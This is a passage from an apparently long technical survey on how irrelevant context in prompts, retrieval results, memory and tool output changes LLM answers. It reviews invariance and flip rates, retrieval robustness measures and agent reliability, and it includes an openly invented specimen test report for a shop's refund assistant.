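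Generation and size do matter when the test stays the same. In Rodionov and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% on GPQA with or without the plays. Lee and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models generally lost less. The largest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion did almost equally well.

### Does length alone do harm?

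A long irrelevant text could make a model's answers worse through its content or merely by making the input longer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting up to 30,000 tokens between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

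The researchers then replaced the filler essays with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% for the two small open models, and by 48% for Llama on a task that involved adding three numbers. Larger commercial models of the time did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, the changes for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 ranged from a loss of seven points to a gain of six. Claude's results include a loss of 67.6 points on one exam, but two of its four rows in the table are identical, which suggests an error.

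In their strictest test, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, and accuracy fell again. On a programming test, Llama's score fell 50 points with masked filler and 19 points with visible blank spaces. It would be strange for masked text to do more damage than visible text.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) repeated the masking with very small models and found the same odd result. Masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered scores by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower them. Masking itself probably does some of the harm, perhaps because it leaves a kind of gap that didn't occur in training. This weakens the masking result as evidence about length, but doesn't affect the result with blank spaces.

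The models in that study only had to look up a value in the text. Four of the five stayed between 97% and 100% correct with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler. Adding one statement that gave a rival value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. Looking up a value is easier than solving a problem with it, which may be why length affected Du and colleagues' models more.

Other recent tests of open models also suggest that competing content does more harm than bulk:

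- Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surrounded a problem with other problems of the same type. Five models coped well with moderate numbers of extra arithmetic problems. They did worse on analogies, where every extra problem contains examples of another possible rule.
- *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Most models stayed accurate with 32 such rules, and some made no mistakes with 128. The exceptions included a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which fell to 65% with 64 rules.

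These tests report average accuracy, so they could miss flips that cancel out. In Zhang and colleagues' per-question results, a text of ten tokens, or about three invented words, was enough to produce measurable INS and WTD. For gpt-5.4, WTD kept rising as they lengthened the text to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens.

The length of the added text also affected which questions the model did worse on. In gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. The shop therefore can't use a cheap test with short texts to find the questions its assistant will fail on when the input is long.

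### Unneeded quantities in arithmetic problems

The steepest drops in accuracy in recent work come from text that a model could easily use by mistake. Yang and colleagues added unneeded quantities to arithmetic problems and tested six models on 100 problems per condition. When they raised the number of distractors in five-step problems from one to fifteen, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% to 19%, and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

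Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined, so a right answer with one flawed step scores zero. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Every problem in the experiment contains at least one distractor, so there is no clean input and the results can't be turned into an invariance rate.

Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing roughly in proportion to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. An exponent of 0.49 would nearly quadruple the error rate between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's step error rate on the five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%, so the formula doesn't fit the whole range. The general finding that distractors do more harm on longer problems is better supported. Rodionov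 and colleagues found something similar with unrelated text, which mostly hurt performance on medium and hard problems.

### Does more reasoning help?

Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning made answers more stable. Going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step lowered its WTD on the same exam from 19.7% to 6.4%. Its accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 81.2%, so having fewer wrong answers does not explain most of the improvement.

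The question 22 / 2 + 9 shows how this might work. On the clean input, gpt-5.4 without reasoning first answered 19, then did the sum in its explanation and corrected itself to 20. With the invented words, it also answered 19 first, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. A model that works out the sum before choosing an answer does not have an early guess that could influence its working.

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce WTD further for gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. On SimpleQA, thinking step by step reduced gpt-4.1's WTD only from 11.8% to 7.6%, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model fails to recall.

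Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and found that the longer answers were less often right. They conclude that longer reasoning hurts when the input contains distractors. This is a correlation, however, and a confusing passage may make a model both write more and answer wrongly, without the length itself doing harm. They also ran this analysis only with hard negatives and clean inputs. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, who changed the effort setting directly and used nonsense. Neither study shows whether a higher effort setting would help with hard negatives.

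Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason less when given unrelated text. When the plays were placed before olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. All five main models they tested reasoned for fewer tokens in this condition, on both the olympiad problems and GPQA.

To check that the irrelevant text caused this, they removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished and let the model continue. Without irrelevant text in the input, it ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it did so 46% of the time. It was stopping before it had checked its work, and it wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

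Less reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut in reasoning, 74%, when it answered a GPQA question after an earlier question, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. Checking matters more on harder problems. The researchers made Gemma 4 31B recheck its olympiad solutions, which raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input and to 71.8% with them removed. Its accuracy was 72.7% when the plays were never in the input.

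Text that resembles the problem seems to have the opposite effect on length. Lee and colleagues found that as the added text became more similar to the question, models reasoned for longer and their accuracy fell. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added facts about the same people and objects to arithmetic problems in Bangla. Qwen3-8B's output grew from about 2,070 to 3,660 tokens on one set, while its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 70.5%. The two reasoning models in that study lost 14 to 20 percentage points and the others up to 41, but the models also differed in their training, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

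A tester should therefore record the number of reasoning tokens alongside the answers, since that number can change even when the effort setting stays the same. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b used about 2,040 reasoning tokens per question in Zhang and colleagues' clean runs and 1,630 in the runs with invented words, though its accuracy barely changed.

### Instability during training

Zhang and colleagues also measured instability at different points in training. They added 1,000 tokens of text to MMLU questions and tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions. INS and WTD rose as the model learned to answer the questions. Some increase is expected because low accuracy limits both metrics.

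Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, changed Olmo's clean accuracy only modestly but made its answers much less stable. Training on preferences between pairs of responses then raised its accuracy but made its answers even less stable.

Two other model families show the same pattern. The finished version of Qwen3.5-9B had a WTD of 21.3%, compared with 13.7% for the base model, although their clean accuracy differed by little more than a point. For Gemma 4 12B, WTD rose from 24.5% to 40.7%, but accuracy also rose by 20 points, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The fragile questions also changed, with a correlation of only 0.01 between the base and finished versions of Gemma. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a product therefore can't rely on an invariance test of the original.

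The training data may matter too. Three versions of Olmo started from the same point and were trained on different data mixtures in the next stage. The version trained on general text and question-answering had an INS of 6.5%, and the one trained on mathematics and code had an INS of 5.2%. The final mixture combined both kinds of data and had the highest INS, 6.9%. These differences are only suggestive because there was one model per mixture.

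### Results for the newest models

No results seem to exist yet for models released since July 2026. The tests published in November 2026 used small open models, partly because researchers need access to a model's internal workings to study why its answers change. Results from small models may not reflect well how the larger models in commercial products behave.

*DERELAB* (2026) gives a model a series of updates to a reasoning problem and counts how often an irrelevant update makes the model wrongly change its answer. On the easier problems, the rate ranged from 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.3% for Gemma 4 31B, with Llama-3.1-70B at 15.2% and GPT-5.1 at 0.9%. Run-to-run randomness can only raise these rates, so the low ones are good evidence of stable answers on this task.

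Confidence was less stable than the answers, and a count of changed answers doesn't capture shifts in confidence. GPT-5.1's confidence shifted only about 1.3 times as much after a relevant update as after an irrelevant one. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence shifted more after irrelevant updates than after relevant ones.

There is little evidence on the effect of irrelevant tool descriptions, which many agents have in their input. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared models that saw only the tool descriptions they needed with models that saw 128, mostly from unrelated domains. With 128 descriptions, average accuracy fell by 2.3 points for one common way of calling tools and rose by 5.5 for another, but changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 35.5. Each condition had only 31 tasks, so the largest loss amounts to two tasks and the largest gain, by GPT-5.4-mini,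 to eleven. The paper suggests that the extra descriptions helped GPT-5.4-mini find the right function.

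## What can a rate for a whole system tell developers, and what can it not?

Most results so far come from putting irrelevant text straight into a model's input. In a product, that text usually passes through other components first, and each of them can drop it, pass it on or let it interfere with something else. A rate for the whole system measures the combined effect on the answer the customer gets.

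In a test of a whole system, even the clean run contains irrelevant text. If the shop sends its assistant only the kettle question, the search step still fetches some passages that have nothing to do with kettles. The test therefore measures the effect of adding more irrelevant text. If the irrelevant passages already there have made the answer wrong, adding the chair page may leave it just as wrong, and the pair counts as a success. The shop can check for this by removing an irrelevant passage and seeing whether the decision changes.

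### Where the text gets in

Users write some of the irrelevant text themselves. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, includes conversations in which a user interrupts planning a wine tasting to ask about hockey tickets, then goes back to the wine.

Irrelevant context can also enter a system through memory. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with a user profile in their input and found that irrelevant details made answers less well grounded and reasoning less accurate. Some models worked the user's background or mood into an explanation of plain facts, and others turned a factual answer into personal advice. Among the Qwen3 models, the score for resisting such details rose from 46.8% with 4 billion parameters to 60.0% with 32 billion. The shop's note about a customer's delivery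 preferences could similarly affect an answer about refunds.

The rest of the text comes from search results and tool output, but components can also remove text. Liu and colleagues found that memory systems that link related conversations identified users' preferences more precisely, and with fewer tokens, than a plain search of the old dialogues. These systems still had trouble when preferences from different areas of life interfered with one another.

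Sometimes a system fails even though no single component is at fault. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Separate tests of the search step and the model could easily miss this failure.

### Finding the weak component

A tester can locate a weakness by adding the same text at successive points and comparing the results. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that the shop's assistant always gives the same output when a run is repeated.

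| Where the tester adds the chair page | Components that still have to handle it | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Search step, model | 0.2% |
| Earlier conversation | Query writer, search step, model | 7% |
| Retrieved passages | Model | 2% |
| Result of the order lookup | Model | 2% |

The search step works, since it rarely passes the irrelevant page from the index to the model. When the page does reach the model among the passages, it changes 2% of decisions. Irrelevant text in the conversation changes 7%, for which there are two possible explanations. The query writer, which turns the conversation into a search query, may be including the chair in the query, so that the search returns the wrong rules. Or irrelevant text may affect the model more in a conversation than in a passage.

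To separate the two explanations, the tester does one more run, leaving the page in the conversation but having the search step return the passages from the clean run. If the figure falls to 2%, the query writer accounts for the other five points. If it stays near 7%, the model is reacting to where the text appears.

*AgentNoiseBench* compares entry points on a larger scale. It disturbs either the user's messages or the tools' output, and leaves the other side alone. On τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without disturbance, 0.72 with disturbed messages and 0.61 with disturbed tools. The paper concludes that models of every family are more sensitive to the tool side. Averaging its results over all the models gives a less uniform picture:

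| Test | No disturbance | Disturbed messages | Disturbed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| VitaBench | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

On VitaBench, another test in which agents deal with users, the two sides did almost equal harm, so the weak point seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Developers can learn little from these numbers about irrelevant text in particular, because redundant information is only one of five disturbances on each side. The others include contradictory requests, failed tool calls and false data. The disturbances were also tuned to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable.

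A tester should record both the final answer and what each component passes on. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier tests for judging memory systems by the final output alone, which mixes up the quality of the memory with the quality of the model. But a better component doesn't guarantee better answers. *AdaMem* (2026) tested its memory system on conversations mixed with one to five times their volume of unrelated requests. The system found 11 to 13 percentage points more of the memories it needed than a rival did, but the difference in correct answers ranged from −0.2 to +7.2 points. A team that measured only the memory step would have expected a larger and steadier benefit.

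### Tools that help only on clean inputs

Adding a component can reverse the ranking of two designs. Lee and colleagues turned three open reasoning models, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, into agents with tools such as a search function and a calculator. They compared the agents with the same models without tools, on NoisyBench's clean inputs and with each of its three kinds of added text.

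The agents did better than the bare model on clean inputs but worse on all three kinds of cluttered input, so clutter must have reduced their performance more. A developer who tested only on clean inputs would choose the agent and could end up with a worse product.

Lee and colleagues offer three explanations. An agent may trust its tools' output too much and treat a distractor as evidence. It may carry a half-formed idea based on the distractor into the input for later steps. The clutter may also lead it to search repeatedly, which brings in more irrelevant text. All three are plausible, and developers can't tell them apart by comparing an agent with a bare model, but they could by adding text at separate points. If over-trust is the cause, for example, the same document should do more harm as a search result than in the opening message.

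The result may not hold for the commercial models of late 2026, which are much larger and have had far more training with tools. But it does show that a developer can't infer an agent's robustness from tests of its model, even when the model, the questions and the added text are the same.

### Three measures for retrieved documents

Retrieval is the most common source of irrelevant text in a question-answering product. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 1,891 questions from five datasets. They used two ordinary search methods to fetch between 5 and 100 documents for each question, and relied on whatever irrelevant text the search returned, without planting any. They ran the models with six different document counts and three document orders: as retrieved, reversed, and re-sorted by a second model.

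Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be the score on question *q* with *k* documents in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) the score with no documents. The *no-degradation rate* is the share of all combinations for which

*f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0).

*Retrieval size robustness* asks whether more documents ever make things worse. It is the share of combinations in which the score with *k* documents is at least as high as the score with every smaller number. *Retrieval order robustness* is the average over questions and sizes of

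1 − 2σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score across the three orders. If the model is right in two orders and wrong in the third, σ is 0.47 and the combination scores only 0.06.

All 11 models scored above 75% on each of the three measures. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly good, given how badly models have done in earlier tests with artificial distractors.

The no-degradation rate is closely related to the harmful flip rate, which the shop already has. When answers are simply right or wrong, the score can fall only if the model was right without documents and wrong with them, so the no-degradation rate is one minus the harmful flip rate, with the retrieved documents as the added text. It isn't an invariance rate, because many of the documents are relevant and *should* change the answer. It is a good measure of whether search as a whole does harm, but it can't show how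 much of the harm comes from irrelevant documents.

None of the three formulas allows for run-to-run randomness. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, with or without documents, comparing single runs would show degradation on 16% of questions by chance alone, giving a no-degradation rate of 84%.

The problem is worse for long answers, where the models appeared least robust. WixQA, a set of 200 customer-support questions, is the dataset closest to the shop's work. Its scores measure how many of the reference answer's word pairs appear in the model's answer. Slightly different wordings therefore almost always get different scores, and any fall counts as degradation. If documents had no effect and no two scores tied, chance would give a no-degradation rate of 50% and a size robustness of 29%. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the result to natural variation in long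 answers. A developer of a support assistant would learn more by grading the assistant's decision than by comparing the wording.

The way a system presents documents also changed the results. Claude models did better when the documents arrived as the output of a search tool instead of as part of the user's message. GPT and Qwen models became less robust when they could choose whether to search. GPT-5 searched only 33% of the time, while the Claude and Gemini models searched more than 99% of the time. When GPT-5 skipped the search, it should have given the same answers that it gives without documents. Cao and colleagues suspect that the description of the search tool, which stays in the input even when the model doesn't use the tool, changed the answers.

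The study also estimates how much a model would gain if extra documents never made its answers worse. The estimated gain was 8 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for the smallest Qwen model. But the estimate uses the best answer so far from up to 18 attempts per question and search method, so some of the gain comes from luck over many attempts.

### What an agent's robustness score covers

Developers can find a ready-made robustness score for agents in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which has twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety. The robustness score is the average of three accuracy ratios, one each for faulty tools, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions.

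The study's score barely tests robustness to irrelevant context. The appendix lists "irrelevant context injection" among the possible changes to an agent's environment, but only at the severe setting. The published results use the medium setting, which renames fields, reformats dates and wraps tool responses in an extra layer. It adds little irrelevant text beyond a few filler words, such as "Please" and "Thank you". An agent with a high score could therefore still be easily distracted by an irrelevant page.

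Much of the robustness to faulty tools may also come from retry code rather than the model. The test starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, and most agents did nearly as well as they did without faults. But the published pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent. The result is still useful for a system that includes such code, but a developer who uses the model without it can't count on the same robustness.

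### Twenty steps at 98%

An agent can be very stable at each step and still change its course in many runs. Suppose it takes 20 steps, and at each one there is a 98% chance that irrelevant text leaves its action unchanged. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole run stays unchanged is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A third of runs would contain at least one changed action. To leave 95% of runs unchanged, the agent would need a rate of 99.7% per step.

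Real steps are not independent, because some tasks are more fragile than others and changes tend to cluster in the same runs. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have a rate of 80% per step and the rest never change. The average per step is still 98%, but now 90% of runs stay unchanged. With an average of 98% at every step, the share of unchanged runs can be anywhere from 60%, if no run has more than one change, to 98%, if all the changes fall in the same runs.

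Other kinds of dependence can increase the number of changes in a run. The input grows with every step, so a rate measured early in a run may not hold later. If the rate is 98% for each of the first ten steps and 95% for each of the next ten, only 49% of runs stay unchanged, again assuming independence. An early change can also cause later ones, because the agent's next step builds on a different history.

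Adding a second agent to check the first may help less if both tend to miss the same errors. Two agents that each overlook 5% of errors would together overlook 0.25% if they missed errors independently, but could overlook nearly the full 5% if they had the same blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

The outcome of a run matters more to the shop than whether the run changed. An agent that checks the policy twice has changed its path but may still pay the right refund. Suppose the agent notices and corrects 80% of its changed actions before they affect the outcome. The chance of a lasting change is then 0.4% per step, and 92% of runs end as they would have without the irrelevant text. Recovery can matter as much as invariance when the agent can undo the action. This is harder for a refund, which the agent can't easily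 take back, than for an order lookup, which it can repeat.

Returning to an earlier point in the run may not be enough either. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent's saved state must include its plans and inferences as well as its data. If the distracting text is still in the saved input, the agent may well make the same mistake again. Rodionov and colleagues' experiment with Shakespeare's plays supports this, since rechecking helped their model much more after they removed the plays.

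The shop should therefore run whole tasks and compare the final records instead of multiplying the rates for single steps. Those rates are still useful for finding where the trouble starts.

### Uses of the rate

The simplest use of the rate is to compare two releases of the same system. The shop runs both on the same questions with the same added pages, so that neither release gets a harder test. It should also keep the result for each question. If the added pages change 60 of 2,000 decisions in each release, the rates are identical, but the two sets of 60 questions could be almost entirely different.

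The same test can catch updates that make a system worse. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration tested. They recommend that developers document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest running such tests automatically and raising an alert when a metric shows a statistically significant change.

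A regression test built from questions that failed last time is good for checking that a known fault hasn't returned, but it gives a misleading rate. Some of those questions failed by chance and will pass next time even if nobody has fixed anything, which will look like progress. The shop needs a random sample for the rate and can keep the old failures as a separate list.

The shop can monitor live traffic without an answer key. Each night, it could copy a few hundred of the day's questions into a test environment where refunds aren't real and run each with and without an added irrelevant page. If the share of decisions that differ between the two runs rises from 4% to 9%, something has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update to the model. Staff can then read just those decisions to see which are wrong, but they will miss every question on which the assistant made the same mistake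 with and without the page.

A team can also use the test to decide whether a release is good enough. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to full use, with stricter ones for agents that act without human review. They point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

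They leave the numbers to each organisation, and a reasonable way to choose them is to start from the harm. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 questions about returns a month and will accept 50 extra wrong decisions caused by stray product pages. If three in ten real inputs contain such a page, those 50 errors come from 3,000 questions, so accuracy may fall by at most 1.7 points when a page is present. A threshold on the invariance rate alone would be harder to justify, because that rate counts every changed answer as a failure, even when the change corrects a mistake. It would also pass a system that ignores everything in its input except the question.

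### What the rate leaves out

The rate doesn't measure correctness, since an assistant can be consistently wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore multiply the geometric mean of their three robustness measures by the average task score. This stops a consistently wrong model from ranking highly, but a model with 90% robustness and 60% accuracy gets the same 54% as one with 60% robustness and 90% accuracy. Those two models need very different repairs, so it is better to report robustness and accuracy separately.

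A rate for a whole system also counts every changed answer equally, regardless of its consequences. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Rabanser and colleagues' safety metrics weight rule violations by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

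The shop could weight its changed decisions in the same way, but readers couldn't see the judgement behind the weights from a single number. If a severe change counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, five severe changes per thousand questions give the same score as twenty minor ones, 0.005. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, because averaging can hide rare disasters. A separate count for each kind of harm is more informative than a weighted total.

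The rate also doesn't apply to kinds of text that the test didn't include, especially text written to mislead the assistant. It can stop applying even if nobody changes the software. If the shop starts selling spare parts, its catalogue will fill with pages about kettle lids and kettle filters, and a page picked at random last month will no longer be typical.

An average also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 2% of all decisions change, and every change concerns refurbished goods, which account for 5% of questions. Customers who ask about those goods would have a 40% chance of a changed decision, and everyone else would have none. The shop can break down the rate by product, language or length of conversation, but it needs enough questions in each group. With 1,000 questions, only 50 would concern refurbished goods.

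These breakdowns don't apply to a new model because each model has its own fragile questions, as Zhang and colleagues found. If the old and new models each change their answers to 300 of the shop's 10,000 questions, and the two sets are unrelated, they will share only about nine questions. The overall rate would stay at 97%, but nearly all the affected customers would be different. Developers therefore need to measure again when they change models, even if the new model has a better published score.

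### A specimen report

A useful report must give readers enough detail to reconstruct the test and understand the harm that the rate reflects. The example report below is for the shop's assistant, and *all its figures are invented*.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release 14, with its prompt, search index, order tool and memory as of 1 June |
| Answer compared | Refund, exchange or refuse, read from the final records |
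| Questions | 2,000 drawn at random from May's logs |
| Irrelevant context | A random catalogue page for each question, added to the retrieved passages; no pages about the same product or about returns |
| Runs | Two clean and two with the page for each question |
| Invariance rate (first run of each kind) | 95.9%, with a 95% interval from 94.9% to 96.7% |
| Changes between identical runs | 2.0% for clean inputs, 2.6% with the page |
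| Clean accuracy | 94.3% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to −0.6 |
| Changed decisions | 82: 50 from right to wrong, 22 from wrong to right, 10 from one wrong decision to another |
| Harm in the 50 losses | 31 refunds wrongly refused, 12 exchanges offered in place of refunds, 7 refunds paid but not owed |
| Most affected group | Refurbished goods: 24 of 120 decisions changed, against 58 of 1,880 for all others |
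| Sensitivity test | 188 of 200 decisions changed correctly when the page did alter the returns rule |
| Not tested | Customer reviews, hard negatives, languages other than English, text chosen by an adversary |
| Repeat the test after | Any change to the model, prompt, search index, tools or memory |

With the page, 4.1% of decisions changed, but identical runs differ 2.3% of the time on average, which leaves 1.8 points for the page itself. Some of the 50 losses would also have happened without the page. The fall in accuracy, 28 decisions in 2,000, is a better guide to the harm because random losses and gains tend to cancel.

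The estimated fall of 1.4 points is within the shop's limit of 1.7, but the interval extends to 2.2, so the test hasn't yet shown that the release is acceptable. The shop can test more questions or find the fault first.

Refurbished goods are the obvious place to look, since decisions about them changed 20% of the time, compared with 3% for other goods. But if the shop found this group by searching dozens of categories for the worst one, 20% is probably an overestimate, and the shop should test new questions about refurbished goods before it redesigns anything.

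## Can invariance be raised without making the system ignore useful context?

A program that answers "refund" to every question is perfectly invariant, but it gives that answer even when the context includes a notice that a clearance kettle can't be returned. Many remedies for distraction cause the same problem to a lesser degree, because they make a system less responsive to its input in general, including useful context.

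Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, acknowledge that a model giving generic, template-like answers would count as perfectly invariant on their measure while having no moral sensitivity. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of the 1,000 short cases in their benchmark, MORPH-1K. The models saw each case first alone and then with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added. The number of features listed often changed, but the average embedding similarity between the two lists stayed between 0.80 and 0.86, and they conclude that the moral content was stable.

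Their calibration gives some protection against this. For each model, they also compared its lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases, and the average similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models. A model that always gave the same list would score 1 on those pairs too, so the gap between its two scores would disappear. The smallest gap they found was about 0.16. But this check is easy to pass, because unrelated cases differ in almost everything and a model can pass by mentioning the topic. A harder check would change a single decisive fact, such as whether an injured man had agreed to the risk.

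### Testing that the answer changes when it should

A *sensitivity test* adds text that changes the correct answer and counts how often the system gives the new one. A developer using retrieval wants this sensitivity as well as invariance. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) includes both in its definition of a robust model, whose performance should improve with relevant text and should not be harmed by irrelevant text.

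The shop can build such a test from the same questions it uses for invariance. It adds a page that reverses the correct decision under the shop's policy, and counts a success only if the assistant moves to the new correct decision. A switch from "refund" to "exchange" is still wrong if the answer should now be "refuse". Some pages should turn a yes into a no and others a no into a yes, because otherwise an assistant that refuses whenever it sees an extra page would score well.

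The relevant pages also have to match the irrelevant ones in length, position and source. If every rule change appeared in a policy document and every distraction on a product page, an assistant could pass both tests by ignoring product pages. It would then miss "clearance, no returns" on the kettle's page.

People don't always agree on whether an added fact should change the answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the circumstances of moral dilemmas. Newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more to these changes than their predecessors did, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less. Judging either trend as an improvement or a fault requires first stating which circumstances should change the verdict.

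### Plotting invariance against sensitivity

A developer can use both rates to plot each system as a point, with invariance on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The best position is the top right corner. The program that always outputs "refund" is at the bottom right.

Release 14 in the specimen report has about 96% invariance and 94% sensitivity. In this example, the shop adds a strict filter that discards search results it classifies as irrelevant. All the figures are invented, and the example leaves out run-to-run noise.

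| System | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "refund" | 100% | 0% |
| Release 14 | 96% | 94% |
| Release 14 with the filter | 99% | 60% |
| Release 14, discarding three quarters of added pages at random | 99% | 23.5% |

The last row is a useful baseline. If a system discards a share λ of added pages without looking at them, its rates become

invariance = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − Inv)

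sensitivity = (1 − λ) × Sens,

where Inv and Sens are its original rates. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the system moves along a straight line to the bottom right corner. A remedy that ends up on this line has achieved nothing that throwing pages away at random would not. The filter ends up well above it, so it does tell relevant pages from irrelevant ones to some extent.

Whether the shop should install the filter depends on how often each kind of page appears. Suppose 3,000 of a month's 10,000 questions come with an irrelevant page and 300 with a page that changes the rule, and every unwanted change is an error. Release 14 makes 120 + 18 = 138 errors, and the filtered version makes 30 + 120 = 150. If only 100 questions come with a rule-changing page, Release 14 makes 126 errors and the filtered version makes 70.

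### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers consider too much invariance to be an error too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed that they could alter the class-determining content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against small changes to an image can make excessive invariance worse. The defended classifiers kept their answer after every sufficiently small change, including some that led people to see a different class.

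This lesson plausibly applies to text, though only by analogy. If a team trains an assistant to ignore pages labelled irrelevant, and a few of those pages contain real exceptions to the rules, the team is training the assistant to overlook exceptions.

### Copying words from the context

The two rates are hard to separate because a model's *attention heads* carry information from useful and irrelevant text alike. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model forms the next one, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. At that position, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

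Niu and colleagues found that a token becomes more likely simply because it has already appeared in the context, an effect they call *contextual entrainment*. It happens even if the context is one random word, such as "Promotion". The repeated token typically became 10 to 100 times more likely, but its probability started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so it usually remained an unlikely answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

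They then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. For questions about capital cities they found 36 out of 1,024, and switching these off removed most of the effect. This did little harm to learning from examples in the prompt, which requires the model to use its context. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by only 0.6 to 3 points. The factual recall results are less reliable. For all fifteen kinds of fact, the edited model's accuracy is identical whether the right answer has to be among its top three tokens or its top ten, which suggests an error. Each kind of fact also had its own set of heads, so a developer would have to know the topic to choose which heads to switch off.

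Copying from the context can't explain all the errors. Yoran and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly without a retrieved passage and wrongly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. The invented words that Zhang and colleagues used also changed results, even though they have almost no overlap with any question or answer.

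### The intrusion pathway

Kukreja and colleagues offer an explanation for the remaining harm. They studied five open models of up to 8 billion parameters completing sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds to a third relative to any token whose logit didn't change. Stating that Berlin is the capital raised the logit by 4.8.

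Adding the irrelevant sentence barely changed the information the model retrieves at the word "Germany". The model also retrieves associations for "Computers", and some attention heads move them to the position where the answer forms. But the heads that attend to answers of the right type give unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a stated answer.

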